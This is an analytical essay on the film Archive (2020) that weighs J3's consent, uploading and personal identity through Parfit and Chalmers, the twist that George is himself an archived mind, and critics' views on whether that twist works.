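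One way to judge an agreement like this is to ask whether J3 would have made it if she had had a decent alternative. Her conduct suggests that she wouldn't. She asked about a J4, and she resisted until she had nothing left to try. Her agreement at the end looks more like resignation than consent. She may also be acting out of love, as people sometimes do when they give up their lives for someone. That could make her choice admirable without giving George any right to ask for it.

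Jules had objected too, and by some accounts George stored her mind against her wishes. If so, he is about to put it into the body of another woman who refused. When J3 puts down the gun, George could still tell her that she doesn't have to do this, but he starts the upload.

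## The archived mind and the ending

George is ready to erase J3 for the sake of a mind stored in a cabinet. Writers disagree about what that mind is. National Review's *On Making Your Dead Wife a Robot* (2020) describes it as a screen avatar that lets people say goodbye properly, while the BFI review describes it as the dead person's preserved consciousness. The distributor's synopsis on Microsoft's store page suggests that even complete success would give George only "a simulacra of Jules".

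### Two hundred hours

According to *Archive Movie Recommendation and Ending Explanation*, the unit stores the mind in analogue form, so the recording wears out like an old tape. Under the Post Death Interment Act, the company guards these recordings as carefully as if they were bodies and buries each unit with the person's remains.

Jules's 200 hours would allow only short daily calls. The BFI review puts the crash two years before the story, which gives about 16 minutes a day. In The Cinemaholic's account, Melvin says the unit has been running for two years and eight months, which gives about 12. Barry guesses from the daughter's age that the calls have gone on for about four years, which gives about 8. The calls in the film are so short that Jules may never use up her hours, and the fading signal is probably the tighter limit.

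Konstantina Buhalis, in *Archive and the Commodification of Death*, sees the service as a new way to profit from grief. Funerals are already expensive (the median American funeral with a burial cost $7,640 in 2019), and bereaved families easily overspend. The archive adds another bill and keeps the dead "on loan", so relatives pay to put off mourning. The calls support the point about mourning. Jules never liked the archive, and Barry thinks she can't stay away from it even though talking to George hurts her. The point about money is weaker, because a company trying to exploit the bereaved would want to sell far more than 200 hours, although the decay may make that impossible.

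Accounts also differ on whether Jules agreed to be archived. Some say George stored her mind against her wishes, while Culture Crypt says she reluctantly agreed before she died. The ending makes most of this disagreement irrelevant, because Jules survived and the only stored mind is that of George, who had wanted the service. But George still believes that she is in the cabinet. If he had promised to leave her mind alone, as The Cinemaholic says, he must think either that she later agreed or that he broke his promise.

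George knew what he was agreeing to. In the same argument, he tried to persuade Jules that being archived wouldn't be so bad, because someone in an archive would have no way of knowing they were dead. He ends up in that state himself. He consented while he was alive and could think it over, but the George in the archive can't change his mind about an arrangement he doesn't know he is in.

### Moving Jules into J3

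The philosopher Derek Parfit worked through a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A machine scans a traveller on Earth, destroys the body and sends the data to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica out of new matter. Parfit argued that whether the replica *is* the traveller matters much less than people think. He thought people should care instead about psychological continuity, meaning that somebody in the future carries on their memories, intentions and character. In his view, a machine can supply this as well as a brain can.

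On Parfit's view, George's plan could give Jules everything that matters in survival if the recording is good enough. But continuity comes in degrees, and George would be loading her from a unit that has been fading for years. The woman who got up from the chair might, to George's advantage, remember loving him but forget her objections to the archive.

Parfit also described a scanner that leaves the traveller alive on Earth with a damaged heart and a few days to live. The traveller can talk to the replica on Mars, who will carry on the traveller's life. Parfit thought that dying this way was about as good as ordinary survival. The archived Jules would be in the same position if the upload copied her and left the original recording in the cabinet. She would remain there with the last of her signal while the copy, who had her memories, left with George, so his "see you soon" would be true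 only of the copy.

In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), David Chalmers separates the question of whether an uploaded mind would be conscious from whether it would be the same person. He thinks a machine that reproduced the workings of a brain in enough detail would probably be conscious. He imagines surgeons replacing his neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job, and finds it implausible that his experience would fade while he went on thinking and talking as before.

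Chalmers is less sure that the upload would be him. If the scan left him alive, the upload would seem to be somebody else, and killing him during the scan would not obviously change that. But if surgeons replaced one per cent of his brain every month, he would not seem to die in any particular month. He therefore prefers gradual uploading.

George takes no such caution with Jules. As he understands it, she has already gone from brain to cabinet in one jump, and he plans a second from cabinet to android. The first jump is the more worrying one. If it failed to carry Jules across, she died in the crash, and nothing George does to J3 can bring her back. If it succeeded, a person can survive a jump of this kind, and the second should be no worse in principle. So George is staking J3's life on a transfer the Archive company made years ago. He can't check whether it worked by talking to Jules,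 because a good replica would sound just like her.

Real work on copying brains is still a long way from George's. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of a whole adult fruit fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, less than a millionth of the volume of a human brain. Imitating the dead is much easier, because it takes only messages, photographs and recordings, and several companies now sell chatbots that do it. Such imitations can sound like the dead, but they give no reason to think that the dead have survived. In May 2025 an AI likeness of Christopher Pelkey, a shooting victim, addressed his killer in an Arizona court with words written by Pelkey's sister.

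### George in the cabinet

The ending reveals that George, who has spent the film trying to save a recorded mind, is a recorded mind himself. Until then, viewers had no reason to doubt that he was conscious, because they had watched him jog, lose his temper and miss his wife. MovieDelic calls him a J4 in spirit and credits him with passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. But the judge in a Turing test sees only the machine's replies, whereas viewers have shared George's memories and his mistaken belief that his wife was the one who died. The film presents him as having experiences, and his goodbye to his daughter would be pointless if he had none. Rothery can decide this about his own character, but his decision isn't evidence about whether real recordings would have experiences.

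It is less clear whether the man in the archive is George. Parfit would probably say that the question doesn't matter much, because enough of George's psychology has continued. Someone who thinks a scan can only make a replica would have to reach a bleaker conclusion, that George died on the road and a newly made mind has spent years grieving for George's wife.

The archive also looks crueller once viewers know what happens between the calls. George has days and nights, a job and a contract, though a customer might imagine that the dead sleep until the phone rings. If he really lives through all two years and eight months, 200 hours of conversation would fill less than one per cent of that time. Barry thinks George's mind invents the station because it couldn't bear so long in isolation. The film shows him living through the time between calls, though he might only seem to remember it.

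Jules knows none of this and hears only a voice on a bad line. In the first call, according to Barry's transcript, she teases George about being all work and no play, then starts to cry and says "I really hope you're happy there". He tells her that it is beautiful where he is, and soon afterwards she hangs up. On a first viewing she sounds like a dead woman who envies the living, but a viewer who knows the ending hears a widow who is unsure where her husband is or whether he still exists.

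The later calls must be stranger for Jules. A woman she doesn't know answers her dead husband's archive and promises to look after him once Jules is gone. Barry is surprised that she doesn't complain to the company. George then comes on the line for what he thinks is their last conversation and ends it by telling his living wife that he will see her soon. He means it as a promise, but she could easily hear it as a threat or a sign that the recording is breaking down.

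### What becomes of the robots

If the station never existed, J1, J2 and J3 never had bodies. This doesn't settle whether they had minds, because George has no body either.

The Cinemaholic reads the other characters as part of a world created to convince George that he is alive. Leisure Byte's *Archive Review and Ending Explanation* agrees, though both pages treat Sinclair as a living man who has entered the programme to repair it. In Barry's and MovieDelic's readings, George made the world himself and the robots are parts of him. Theo James supports this view, telling Collider that George was "manifesting it all in his own brain" as he declined. A company trying to comfort a dead engineer also seems unlikely to give him armed raiders and an impatient boss.

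People who interpret the robots as parts of George disagree about which parts they represent. Looper reads them as stages in accepting a loss: J1 barely understands it, J2 clings, and J3 tries to move on. MovieDelic sees J2's death as George's own wish to die. Barry thinks it expresses guilt, because George was driving and believes he killed his wife and child. Barry's reading fits the car in J2's dream, but George isn't supposed to know about the child until J3 tells him.

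The pregnancy is the best reason to doubt that J3 is only a part of George. Jules had kept it from him, so he couldn't have supplied it from memory. Leisure Byte suggests that George pulled in data from the real woman at the other end of the line when he tried to download Jules. He might also have noticed something before the crash without admitting it to himself, which would also keep Barry's reading possible. Barry's evidence for a separate J3 is that Jules can hear her voice, but this shows only that the archive can transmit more than one voice, and a single mind can produce two.

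If J3 has a mind of her own, overwriting her is still wrong for the same reasons as before. If she is part of George, he harms nobody else, but he deserves little credit because he believed he was erasing someone who had begged him not to. The same reasoning applies to J2's legs. Although Rothery still chose to spend most of a film on a robot who becomes distraught over a prettier rival, the ending partly answers the complaint that J2's jealousy is sexist, since it may now be one man's idea of how women behave.

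### Whether anything prepares for the twist

Richard Scheib, who reviews for Moria, admired the film until its last minutes. He complains that the film contains no anomalies that later make sense, and that the twist arrives as though the filmmakers had no idea how to finish.

George is wrong about the anomaly. He tells Sinclair and Melvin that the connection fails only when he calls Jules, not when she calls him. Leisure Byte explains that the dead can receive calls from the living but can't make them. Later he contacts customer service, which has no record of sending anyone to fix his unit, and he discovers that he is talking to a program. Jules, not George, cries in their conversations, which is odd if he is the one in mourning. In a flashback, George also says that archived people wouldn't know they were dead.

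Some of the other clues are weaker. Rothery told Francisco to look for the geisha. J2 studies a painting of one, and a geisha is the last thing George sees when his life flashes before his eyes. Rothery added that viewers will understand this only at the end, so the geisha works as a clue only on a second viewing. MovieDelic also counts an unexplained wolf and the gun that George receives for emergencies as clues. Rothery told Lee that the station's constant breakdowns, which look like another hint, simply reflect his liking for derelict technology.

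Several viewers guessed the ending. Noah Richman (2020), in *"Archive" is a stunning yet slightly uneven film*, guessed it early and was let down. *Archive Movie Recommendation and Ending Explanation* includes a note from about halfway through, "I bet you $100 that George is the dead one." Heaven of Horror's reviewer also guessed it, thought it would be the best possible ending, and cheered when it came. These viewers may have relied on other films as much as on the clues, since J.B. Spins (2020) expects most experienced science-fiction fans to spot the twist and hope that Rothery won't use it. Craig J. Koban (2020) agrees with Scheib that the film never gives the twist away, but counts this in its favour because the twist still obeys the story's rules.

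Scheib's suspicion that Rothery didn't know how to finish is also mistaken, although Rothery's accounts of the ending differ. He told Borrowing Tape, much as he told Dex, that he had it in mind from early on. But Francisco reports that the film was originally going to end by revealing that Jules was dead and archived. Both can be true if Rothery dropped this version during the couple of months in 2011 when he worked out the story. He told Francisco that a dead Jules is the first ending anybody would think of. So he gave that secret away early and challenged himself to find another use for the archive. James remembers the final version as "pretty much always there", but he joined the project in 2016.

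### Whether the twist spoils the film

Scheib's main objection, which doesn't depend on the clues, is that the ending turns the whole drama into a red herring, like the discovery that it was all a dream. Screen Anarchy makes a similar complaint about the film's themes. Richman would accept such a twist in a half-hour episode of *The Twilight Zone*, but not after two hours.

Other critics think the ending improves what came before. Inverse's *Archive is a gorgeous new sci-fi movie with a gut-punch twist* (2020) concedes that the ending may be predictable but calls it effective and "airtight". That is too generous, since the pregnancy alone needs explaining. Newman suggests following George's gradual loss of coherence on another viewing. James told Collider that the scenes in which George loses his grip on reality were probably the hardest to play. Leisure Byte's reviewer had thought George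 insensitive for making robots with feelings and then forgetting them, and loved the film much more after the revelation.

Steve Morrissey of MovieSteve comes closest to a fair verdict when he calls the ending "a bit of a cheat" that is still satisfying in its own way. How much the ending spoils the film depends on what a viewer cared about. The raiders, the lawsuit and the armed team never threatened anyone, so viewers who enjoyed the thriller have good reason to feel cheated. But when a story turns out to be a dream, the hero usually wakes up unharmed, and George doesn't wake up. His loneliness was real, he did lose Jules, and he learns he has a daughter only minutes before he loses her too.

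The ending weakens J2's story more. Her death made Martin cry and is one of the scenes Scheib admired most, but the ending leaves it unclear whether anyone drowned. The film is nearly over by then, so Rothery leaves no time to think about it. Richman's complaint about the length is also hard to answer. National Review's critic admired the last scenes but still thought the story might have worked better at half the length, as a single hour of television.
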